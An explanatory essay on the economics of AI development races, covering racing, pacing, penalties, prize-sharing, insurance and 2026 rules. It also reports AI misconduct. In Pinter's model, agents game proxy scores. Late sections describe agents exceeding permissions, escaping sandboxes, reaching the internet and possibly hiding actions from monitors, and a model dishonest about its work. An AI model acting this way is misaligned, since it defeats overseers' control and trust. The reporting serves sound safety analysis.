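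### Why very fast research may not end the race

If the hazard is constant, a firm slightly above the limit is in as much danger as one far above it. Both thresholds then fall towards zero as g approaches 1, so fast enough safety research would rule out racing for any given hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that is zero at the limit and rises in proportion to how far the leading firm exceeds it. Faster safety research still favours pacing, but it also keeps racing firms closer to the limit, where the danger is small. As a result, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can develop.

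In the example, racing at g = 0.5 is an equilibrium unless each year of full-speed progress beyond the limit raises the hazard by more than about 0.088 a year. That threshold is about 0.030 at g = 0.9, and it never falls below 0.015. If each extra year of progress adds only 0.01 to the hazard, racing is still an equilibrium however fast safety research goes.

In this version too, firms that care more about distant profits are more inclined to pace, because the hazard in a race is highest in its later years.

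### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

A firm can see the models its rival has released but may know little about those still in development. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. During the delay, one firm can race while its rival, believing that both are pacing, continues at speed g. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, it can't catch up.

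Pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough, and how short depends on the hazard. With g at 0.5, the constant-hazard version gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.105 | 8 months |
| 0.11 | 17 months |
| 0.12 | 39 months |
| 0.15 or more | Any delay |

Research that lowered the hazard by an eighth, from 0.12 to 0.105, would leave pacing possible but much more fragile. If g also rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.55, the longest tolerable delay would go back up to about 33 months. Outside evaluators working inside a firm could help by reporting its progress before release, so that rivals learn of it sooner. But racing remains an equilibrium in this version at every delay, so openness makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

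In the model, a system endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. This leaves out accidents inside the company, which would give it another reason not to race in secret.

### Does waiting reduce the danger?

When firms pause in this model, their existing systems stay dangerous until the safety limit catches up with them. Fudenberg and Koh call this state risk, a term from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). Goff (2025) explains that state risk applies for each unit of time at a fixed level of technology. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, for example by running an experiment that nobody has tried before.

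A society that needs new technology to become safe can reduce state risk by moving faster. Suppose it has to pass through ten year-long stages of development, with a state hazard of 0.02 a year and an additional hazard of 0.01 at each transition.

| | Hazard from the state | Hazard from transitions | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.20 | 0.10 | 26% |
| Five years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
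| Five years, with each transition twice as dangerous | 0.10 | 0.20 | 26% |

Moving twice as fast halves the time the society is exposed to the state hazard, but doesn't change the transition risk if the same experiments happen earlier. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, as in the last row. Even then, standing still never minimises the overall risk as long as there is any state risk.

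This supports racing less than it first appears to, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider an acceleration that affects every sector equally, so safety technology arrives sooner too. They also expect a richer society to spend more on safety. An AI race may instead speed up capabilities and leave safety research behind, which is the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe. In their model, safety improves over time even if capabilities don't, so a firm above the limit becomes safer by waiting. If safety improved only when capabilities did, waiting above the limit would prolong the danger.

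### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan includes both kinds of danger and assumes that they contribute equally when labs go at full speed. In the model, three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power for capability research. They use another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up each month, and a year of safety research lowers the hazard at each later stage by about 64%. Without this learning, delay would only add months of exposure, and the labs would not slow down even under a common rule.

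Gan measures the benefit of another month's delay by how much it lowers the cumulative hazard, and defines a lab's hurdle as the smallest reduction for which it would accept the delay. If labs chose one research share together, their hurdle would be only 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their payoff a month later.

A racing lab requires 8.3 points. Discounting accounts for the same 0.25. The hazard externality adds 0.50, because each lab considers only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so delay must remove three times as much danger to be worth the same to the lab. The contest for commercial leadership adds 7.5, because each month's head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 7.8%, and leadership makes up half of what the labs have at stake.

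The table shows what this means for Gan's takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
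| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the importance of a head start to make the model produce that share. The 7.5 points are therefore what remains after accounting for discounting and the hazard externality. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth to a real lab.

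The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if Gan removes the contest first but only 39% if Gan removes the hazard externality first, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will speed up for a much smaller prize.

Lowering the starting chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25% reduces a racing lab's hurdle to 1.7 points and the contest's average share to 44%. If that chance is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make labs go faster than Gan assumes they do. The calibration also fails if takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, because speeding up then avoids so much exposure that no value for the head start makes an even split of computing power an equilibrium. If Gan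 keeps the original value for the head start, labs race as fast as the model allows.

### More productive safety research in Gan's model

When safety research becomes more productive in this model, the labs race faster, although the risk still falls.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept their speed | Share for capability research the labs choose | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
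| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When safety research speeds up, labs race faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. They respond similarly if every lab must devote more of its computing power to safety. Raising the required share from 5% to 25% increases the share for capability research to 75% and lowers the risk to 54%.

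This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety research favours pacing, but the models differ in what the research does. In the constant-hazard version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a faster limit means labs give up less by pacing, but racing is just as dangerous. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger at every speed. Each month of delay removes a larger proportion of the remaining danger, but there is less danger left to remove. At the labs' racing speed, the second effect is slightly stronger, so delay becomes a little less valuable and the labs speed up.

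Safety research in Gan's model therefore both raises the limit and lowers the hazard, as most real research probably does. It still reduces the risk overall, but doubling its productivity leaves the risk at 44%, while a common rule lowers it to 6% with no improvement in research. However, a rule that strict would stretch takeoff to almost six years. With delay capped at one year, as in the earlier table, the risk is 47%, slightly higher than when the productivity of safety research doubles.

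### Racing can slow safety research down

Fudenberg and Koh fix g in advance, and Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing deprives safety research of what it needs. They build on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

In Carlsmith's model, development is safe while the most capable AI that a developer has built stays below the most capable AI that the developer could build safely. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith names three things that help keep it there. Safety progress raises the level that developers can reach safely. They use risk evaluation to find out how close they are to that level, and capability restraint to stop before they pass it.

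Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of risk evaluation, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or hidden aims. A warning from such a test has little value if the developer can't stop. Methods for controlling untrusted AI also have little value in that case, because most researchers expect them to work only up to a certain level of capability. Racing weakens restraint, so it makes existing safety research less useful, and it also leaves less time for further research.

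If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. Fudenberg and Koh's model already captures part of this, because the limit rises with calendar time while racing firms move further away from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that competition moves people and AI systems from safety work to capability work.

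Such a shift would make the safety limit rise more slowly during a race. Suppose it rises at 0.5 when firms race but at 0.7 when they pace, because pacing frees researchers and computing power for safety. With a constant hazard and α − β at 0.2, pacing together beats racing together once the hazard reaches 0.06. Firms that assumed the racing rate would put that threshold at 0.10, so at hazards between 0.06 and 0.10 they might reject pacing even though it would benefit them both.

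The effect could also go the other way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the argument that alignment research needs frontier models, both to study and to use as researchers. Results from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones, and a more capable model may find solutions that people have missed. Suppose the limit rises at 0.2 plus 0.3 times the speed of development. In a race it still rises at 0.5, but firms that keep to the limit slow the research that raises it, so development and the limit both settle at a speed of about 0.29. Pacing together is now better than racing only if the hazard is at least 0.14.

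There is some evidence for this second possibility. The agents that designed training methods for Chen and colleagues tested most of their ideas on small open models, so the work didn't require testing on each new frontier system. The agents themselves ran on a model close to the frontier of its time, and a less capable model might have done worse. But a developer that paused capability research could keep using its best existing model for safety research, and would have more computing power to run it.

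## What changes when developers pay for harm or share the prize

A developer in a race considers only the harm it would bear itself. In the introduction's example, it bears 100 of a total loss of 1,000, so research that halves a 10% risk lowers its expected loss by only 5. If a regulator made it bear 600, the same research would lower its expected loss by 30. Customers, insurers and even rivals can also change what a developer pays or gains, though they care about different harms. The numbers in the examples below are again invented.

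### Customers who pay for safer models

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. Air Canada similarly had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In Tsoy's analysis, the AI company pays nothing for such accidents, but it can charge its clients more for a language model that causes fewer of them.

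The AI company invests in safety first and negotiates its fees afterwards. Suppose a safer model would save each of ten agencies 60 a year, and the company has half the bargaining power. It can raise each fee by 30 and earn an extra 300, while the industry gains 600 in total. If the improvement costs 400 a year, the company won't make it. The agencies would gain by paying for it together, but each negotiates its own fee.

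Client firms can also train the model further on their own data. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. But more competition can reduce safety investment, since it shrinks the profit that each firm has to protect. Suppose the firms' products are moderately similar and accidents halve whenever the amount of safety data doubles. By Tsoy's formulas, two firms each aim for about 15% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit. Five firms each aim for 53% more than would maximise theirs, but 17% less than each firm does when there are only two. If there are enough clients, the AI company does all the safety work itself, because each improvement it makes benefits every client.

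As long as clients do some of the safety work, the effect of research on accidents depends on how much they choose to spend. A training method that halves accidents for a given amount of safety data reduces the cost of accidents by only 29%, because clients then collect less data. Research that halves the price of safety data also reduces the cost of accidents by 29%, but only because clients then collect 41% more of it.

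In Tsoy's model, a regulator could raise safety through audits, fines or subsidies. Audits that enforce a minimum standard never reduce total safety investment, but a very strict standard can stop clients from adopting AI or drive the AI company out of the market. Fines for accidents lower clients' profits but give them a stronger reason to invest in safety. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at the taxpayer's expense. They work best when paid to clients, unless the clients no longer do any safety work, in which case they should go to the AI company. Tsoy assumes that the regulator can enforce every rule perfectly.

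The model excludes catastrophic risks by design. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers. It has little reason to pay for one that is less likely to escape human control, because the agency would bear only a tiny share of the resulting loss.

### When prices discipline the AI agents

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether prices could restrain misaligned AI agents that their owners can't fully control. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements but doesn't write on its behalf. In the model, each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent values both the firm's profit and a proxy score, and it can divert capacity from useful work to raise that score. For example, it might pass a software test without writing software that works.

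When agents throughout the economy divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so each agent gives up more profit by diverting another unit. Pinter calls this price discipline.

The discipline weakens if diversion also raises the chance of a shared loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Such a loss reduces profits but leaves the proxy score unchanged, so an agent that expects one has less reason to do useful work. In one of Pinter's examples, where the loss destroys 99% of output, the economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of their capacity and a loss probability of about 14%, or with agents diverting about 87% and a loss probability of about 99%.

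Safety research that reduces the weight agents put on the proxy score may therefore do little until the weight falls below a threshold. In the same example, high diversion is the only possible outcome when the weight is above about 0.027. Cutting the weight from 0.03 to 0.018 would make zero diversion possible, but the economy could stay at high diversion because a loss would still be likely. High diversion stops being a possible outcome only when the weight falls below about 0.017.

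Firms can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the proxy score harder to fake. Pinter finds that more verification doesn't always make people better off. When every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise. Each firm then gains less than it expected, and useful work becomes less profitable for the agents. But moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification makes people better off, because it reduces diversion and the risk of a common loss without reducing useful output.

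Pinter had no measurements of how much capacity real agents divert, so the paper uses plausible values supplied by AI models. Four models each gave three assessments of a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. The common risk hardly adds to diversion in any of these cases. However, the models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which put the chance of a common loss at about 68% and 83%.

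Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and notes that the low diversion is largely an input to the model. The exercise is also odd evidence about misalignment because it relies on AI systems' estimates of how often AI systems misbehave. The model is more useful for showing that market discipline can fail when the risk is shared than for showing that market discipline currently works.

### How a penalty changes the race

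The racers in Tan's model ignore D because they suffer it whoever deploys. A penalty that falls only on the side that deploys would not cancel out. Suppose a regulator charges the leader L if its system is unsafe. The leader's expected payoff falls by (1 − π)L, while the follower's stays the same. The preemption threshold becomes:

V = (I + (1 − π)L) / (π(1 − 2S))

If the winner takes everything and L = 2D, this equals the social threshold from the earlier section, because the penalty equals the two sides' combined loss. The table uses the same values as that section (I = 10, S = 0 and D = 1,000).

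| π | Threshold with no penalty | Threshold with a penalty of 100 | Threshold with a penalty of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 120 | 2,020 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 22 | 233 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 11 | 30 |

Research that raises π from 50% to 90% lowers the threshold by 9 without a penalty and by 98 with a penalty of 100, so the penalty greatly increases the effect of research on when the racers deploy. If the prize is 500, the racers deploy once π reaches 2% without a penalty, 18% with a penalty of 100 and 80% with a penalty of 2,000.

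The next table uses the earlier example of a prize that starts at 5 and grows by 10% a year. As before, λ is the rate at which researchers learn to make systems safe.

| Penalty | Learning rate | Years until deployment | π at deployment | Expected cost to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | λ = 0.2 | 8.8 | 83% | 172 |
| None | λ = 0.4 | 7.5 | 95% | 51 |
| 100 | λ = 0.2 | 13.1 | 93% | 72 |
| 100 | λ = 0.4 | 9.3 | 98% | 24 |

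The last column excludes the penalty itself. Doubling the learning rate brings deployment forward by almost four years with the penalty, compared with just over one year without it. Faster research still removes about two-thirds of the expected cost in both cases, and the penalty more than halves the remaining cost.

A penalty that is too small can bring back the dangerous valley, in which research leads to a deployment that leaves society worse off. Suppose the prize is 50 and the penalty is 100. At a π of 0.5, neither racer deploys. If research raises π to 0.9, one of them deploys, at an expected loss of 165 to the two sides together. Without the penalty, they would have deployed at a π of 0.5, at an expected loss of 985. Because the small penalty prevents a harmful deployment at 0.5 but not at 0.9, research can now trigger one. A penalty of 2D prevents this, as long as nobody outside the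 race would suffer from the catastrophe.

Tan says a penalty of 2D eliminates the suicide region, the range in which racers deploy although both would be better off if neither did. This is true only if the region is measured against the social threshold. The penalty also raises the leader's own break-even threshold, to 344 when π is 0.9. If the prize is 300, the leader expects to lose 40 by deploying and 100 by following, so it still deploys, but only to avoid coming second. Its deployment now benefits the two sides together, however, because the penalty is paid to somebody else and destroys nothing.

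### Why the money has to come first

Nobody could collect a penalty after human extinction, and a smaller disaster might still bankrupt the company responsible. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up the penalty money before they deploy. An independent custodian could hold it in escrow, or the developer could issue a catastrophe bond and a separate legal entity would hold the money. The developer would get the money back once its system had proved safe, but would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

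This rule doesn't quite match the formula, in which the chance of paying is 1 − π. If every uncertified deployment costs the developer 100, its threshold is 220 when π is 0.5 and 122 when π is 0.9. With a certificate, the threshold falls to 20 and 11 respectively. Research then affects the decision mainly by helping the developer get a certificate, and a developer might learn to pass the certifier's tests without making its system much safer. Tan points out that the scheme also needs auditors who can observe what developers do.

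No company or government has enough money to post a penalty of 2D when D is the cost of global ruin. Tan therefore takes the formula to show that any increase in L helps, even if it falls short of 2D, and thinks 2D could be a realistic target for serious disasters that people would survive. Tan also argues that a penalty for survivable failures would deter existential ones, because misalignment causes both and a developer can't tell in advance which it will get. That seems plausible for precautions that work against both, but a developer could also reduce small accidents without reducing the worst danger.

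A capped penalty matters less as the prize grows. With a penalty of 100 and a prize of 10,000, the racers deploy once π passes about 1%. Tan accepts that a developer may think strategic dominance is worth losing its deposit. The penalty also has to bind both sides, which is difficult when the rivals are countries. If π is 0.5, the prize is 100 and only one side faces the penalty, that side no longer wants to deploy first, but its rival still does.

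### Giving the rival a share

Sharing the prize makes coming second less costly. Setting the preemption threshold equal to the social threshold, with no penalty, gives the share that the follower needs:

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the required share is close to half until the system is very safe. The third column of the table shows what happens if the rivals agree on the share required when π is 0.9 and never change it.

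| π | Share the follower needs | Preemption threshold if the share stays at 47.6% | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 420 | 2,020 |
| 0.9 | 47.6% | 233 | 233 |
| 0.99 | 33.3% | 212 | 30 |

Under the fixed share, research lowers the preemption threshold much less than the social threshold, because only the social threshold depends on D. If π is 0.5, the rivals deploy far too early. If π is 0.99, each would rather let the other go first until the prize reaches 212, although deployment is worthwhile for the two together once the prize reaches 30. A penalty of 2D adjusts automatically as π rises, but a prize-sharing agreement would need new terms each time the rivals revised their estimate of π.

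Tan sees some merit in setting the share too high, because rivals who wait too long lose only some of the benefits of AI, while those who deploy too early might lose everything. But at a share of one half, neither side would ever prefer to lead, even with a perfectly safe system, because the leader alone pays the cost of deployment.

Penalties and prize sharing work well together because sharing lowers the penalty needed. At a π of 0.9, restoring the social threshold takes a penalty of 2,000 if the follower gets nothing, 950 if it gets a quarter of the prize, and 320 if it gets 40%. Sharing could therefore replace much of the penalty that nobody can afford to post.

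### The windfall clause

Tan gives the windfall clause as an example of prize-sharing, but the best-known version would pay good causes rather than rival developers. Under this 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, AI developers would promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. A developer that lost the race would benefit only to the extent that it values those causes.

A donation can still weaken the race by making winning less valuable, but in Tan's model it has to be twice as large as a payment to the rival to have the same effect. Moving 10% of the prize from the leader to the follower narrows the gap between their payoffs by 20%, while giving 10% to charity narrows it by 10%. At a π of 0.9, restoring the social threshold would take a donation of about 95% of the prize, compared with a 47.6% share for the follower.

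*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a windfall clause to Armstrong's model of a race between teams, in which enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. The paper uses a similar scale for donations, where 0 means that a firm is as happy to donate the money as to keep it and 1 means that it finds the donation as bad as a disaster.

With two firms, moderate enmity and public capabilities, the risk of disaster without a clause is about 23%. If firms rate donations at 0.2 and the winner gives away half the prize, the risk falls to 13% and both firms can expect to do better than without the clause. If the winner gives away everything, neither firm gains by cutting safety and the risk disappears. Both firms would still accept this clause if they rated donations below about 0.42, because they would value the added safety more than the lost profit.

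Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, they would accept the full donation at any rating below about 0.67. Safety research can make firms less willing to sign. If it halved the share of performance that firms give up for safety, the risk in a two-firm race without the clause would fall from 23% to 12%, but the rating below which both firms accept the full donation would also fall, from 0.42 to 0.34. Some firms that would have signed before the research would then refuse, leaving a 12% risk that the clause could have removed.

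A clause signed early can also survive as firms learn who is ahead. The paper concludes that the leader may then want a smaller donation but would still prefer the original clause to none. By the paper's formulas, however, a leader that would be fairly safe anyway does better with no clause, because the clause adds too little safety to make up for the donation. If firms rate donations at 0.4 and the winner gives away everything, this applies to any leader that would be more than 60% safe without the clause.

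These results depend on conditions that would be hard to meet. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single firm can block it. The winner must also keep its promise when it may have become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The paper argues that firms gain so much from the clause that they have a strong reason to find credible ways to commit, but such ways may not exist. Finally, the winner must be able to divide the prize. A company can donate profits, but a government that wins a military advantage would find it harder to give half of it away.

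### The rules in late 2026

American law does not yet include anything like Tan's penalty. Tam, in *United States*, a November 2026 overview of the rules for frontier developers, describes a federal approach based mainly on voluntary measures, including the White House accord. Bills in Congress would require independent audits and evaluations before deployment, and would create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law. States have gone further:

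| State | When the rules apply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| New York | From January 2027 | The RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety, takes effect |
| Illinois | Audits from 2028 | Independent auditors check each year whether developers comply |

California's law is the only one of these already in force in late 2026. According to *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026), a large developer must publish a summary of its safety assessments before it deploys a new frontier model. It must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation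 if the developer fails to publish or report, or makes materially false statements.

The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single violation costs at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. More importantly, the penalty doesn't depend on how dangerous the system is. A developer that publishes worrying results can comply as fully as one that publishes excellent results, so better safety evidence doesn't reduce what it owes. Publication could still reward safety indirectly if customers compare the results and pay more for the safer model, as in Tsoy's market. Illinois's audits may help customers trust such comparisons, but only from 2028.

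The European Union has larger penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. These fines give developers a reason to produce adequate safety evidence, but less reason to exceed the legal requirements. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, is closer to Tan's penalty in one respect. It makes producers of defective software pay for injuries and property damage without proof of fault, so a developer saves money if its product causes less harm. This incentive depends on victims surviving to claim compensation and the company being able to pay it.

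The United States has not settled who should pay when a frontier system causes serious harm. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports a dispute over whether to give developers a liability shield. Opponents argue that the threat of liability pushes developers to manage risks. In Tan's model, a shield would set L to zero. Tan thinks a warning shot would slow the race only if it were severe enough to bring in liability or prize-sharing. Safety incidents in the summer of 2026 revived the debate about regulation, but Mondaq judged in October that the competing bills were unlikely to advance soon.

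### What insurers can add

Insurance could make safety evidence financially valuable to developers sooner than legislation could. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) describes the theory that safer systems will earn lower premiums, which would give developers a reason to make their systems safer and prove it. Insurers often test AI systems in simulations before selling a policy, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls a de facto audit.

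Insurance's effect on deployment depends on whether the premium follows the risk. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay the penalty of 100 in Tan's model for a flat premium of 30. The preemption threshold is then 80 at a π of 0.5 and 44 at 0.9, so research lowers it by 36 instead of 98. If the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, it is 50 at the lower level of safety and 10 at the higher one, and the thresholds return to their uninsured values of 120 and 22. An insurer that can't tell a safe system from a dangerous one would therefore weaken the incentive the penalty was meant to create.

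The AI insurance now available is small compared with the largest companies' potential liabilities. Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, while insurers that specialise in AI put those liabilities at tens of billions of dollars or more. The head of one AI insurer told the Hindustan Times that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. If new evidence convinced an insurer that the yearly chance of a full $50 million claim was 1% instead of 2%, the fair premium would fall by $500,000 a year. That might pay for a few safety tests but would hardly affect the release date of a major model.

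Many insurers are instead trying to limit their exposure. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some insurers cover AI explicitly, some exclude it and others don't mention it in their policies. AI Central reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Exclusions leave businesses to bear more of the cost of these claims themselves, which may make them more willing to pay for a safer model.

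Insurers worry most about many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. But a fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once, and insurers usually set prices as if claims were independent. A developer can show in simulations that its model seldom makes mistakes, but an insurer can learn little from this about the rare mistake that would affect every client at the same time.

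## What developers did when their safety evidence changed

AI companies don't publish the values of π, D or V behind their release decisions, so economists can't fit a race model to those decisions. But in the second half of 2026, several companies cited safety findings as a reason for releasing, restricting, delaying or dropping a model. Their announcements show roughly what each company had learned and how much time it lost by its decision. The decisions may have other explanations, because a company that slows down for safety may also have commercial or political reasons.

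### Releases that safety work made possible

The first mass-market chatbots relied on a training method that safety researchers had helped develop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

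Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models more useful and less likely to give abusive or false answers. A company would want such a model even if it cared nothing for safety, so it is hard to say how much the safety gain influenced decisions to release it. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. If so, chatbots would probably have arrived only a little later without RLHF.

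The release of GPT-6 Astra is closer to the release decision in the models, because OpenAI had evidence of a specific danger and then evidence that it had reduced that danger. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked targets it had no permission to attack 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after it disclosed the attack.

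Astra was also the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's scale (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI therefore released a model that it considered better behaved but capable of more harm, and restricted its most dangerous capabilities.

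The 0% result is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about and reported the score itself. Passing one test is also little evidence about other kinds of failure. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release, too. According to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, and a company that believes this loses sales every week it waits. With a worse test result, OpenAI might have waited, or added restrictions and released Astra on the same day.

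Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, described earlier, are the same model with different safeguards. The safeguards gave Anthropic an option between releasing the full model to everyone and withholding it. As an invented example, suppose an unrestricted public release would earn a developer 100 at an expected cost to itself of 150. The developer would withhold the model. If safeguards cut the earnings to 90 and the expected cost to 30, it would release the restricted version for an expected gain of 60. Whether other people also gain depends on how much of the remaining risk falls on them. If they bore a further expected cost of 80 and received no benefit, the release would produce a combined expected loss of 20.

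Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards is an option missing from the simplest models of deployment decisions, in which a developer that learns of a higher risk can only deploy or hold back.

### Pauses and cancellations

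Four decisions in 2026 cost their developers a known or roughly known amount of time.

| Decision | Safety evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses frontier training in August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models in September | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
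| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra in September | The model did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its permissions | Roughly two to seven weeks until a successor came out |
| Anthropic delays training its next model in November | No new incident, but a higher standard | At least six weeks |

In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, training aimed at deployment stopped for two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI released Astra six days later, and much of the delay may therefore have affected later models.

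OpenAI paused training and internal use of its frontier models in September after its agents exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of other agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. In a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says that weaknesses in its software and services let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, but that it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

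The pause was short because the problem was specific and engineers could fix it. A finding that a model had acquired dangerous aims might take far longer to resolve, and OpenAI's response to a leak in its containment is little evidence of how it would respond to such a finding. OpenAI also decided for itself when the problem was solved. In a separate review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

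OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms can hold back together only if each learns soon enough that its rival has sped up. This delay is well within the limits in the earlier examples, but a rival could not have relied on OpenAI's public statements to know whether the pause was still in force.

OpenAI also had legal and regulatory reasons to stop. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) connects the pause with agents that accessed government websites without permission. A company in that position faces possible lawsuits and new regulation whether or not it worries about catastrophe. In Tan's model, this is a penalty that falls on OpenAI and not on its rivals, which is the kind of loss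 that does deter a racer.

### The model that OpenAI dropped and its successor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped the release. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal), the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

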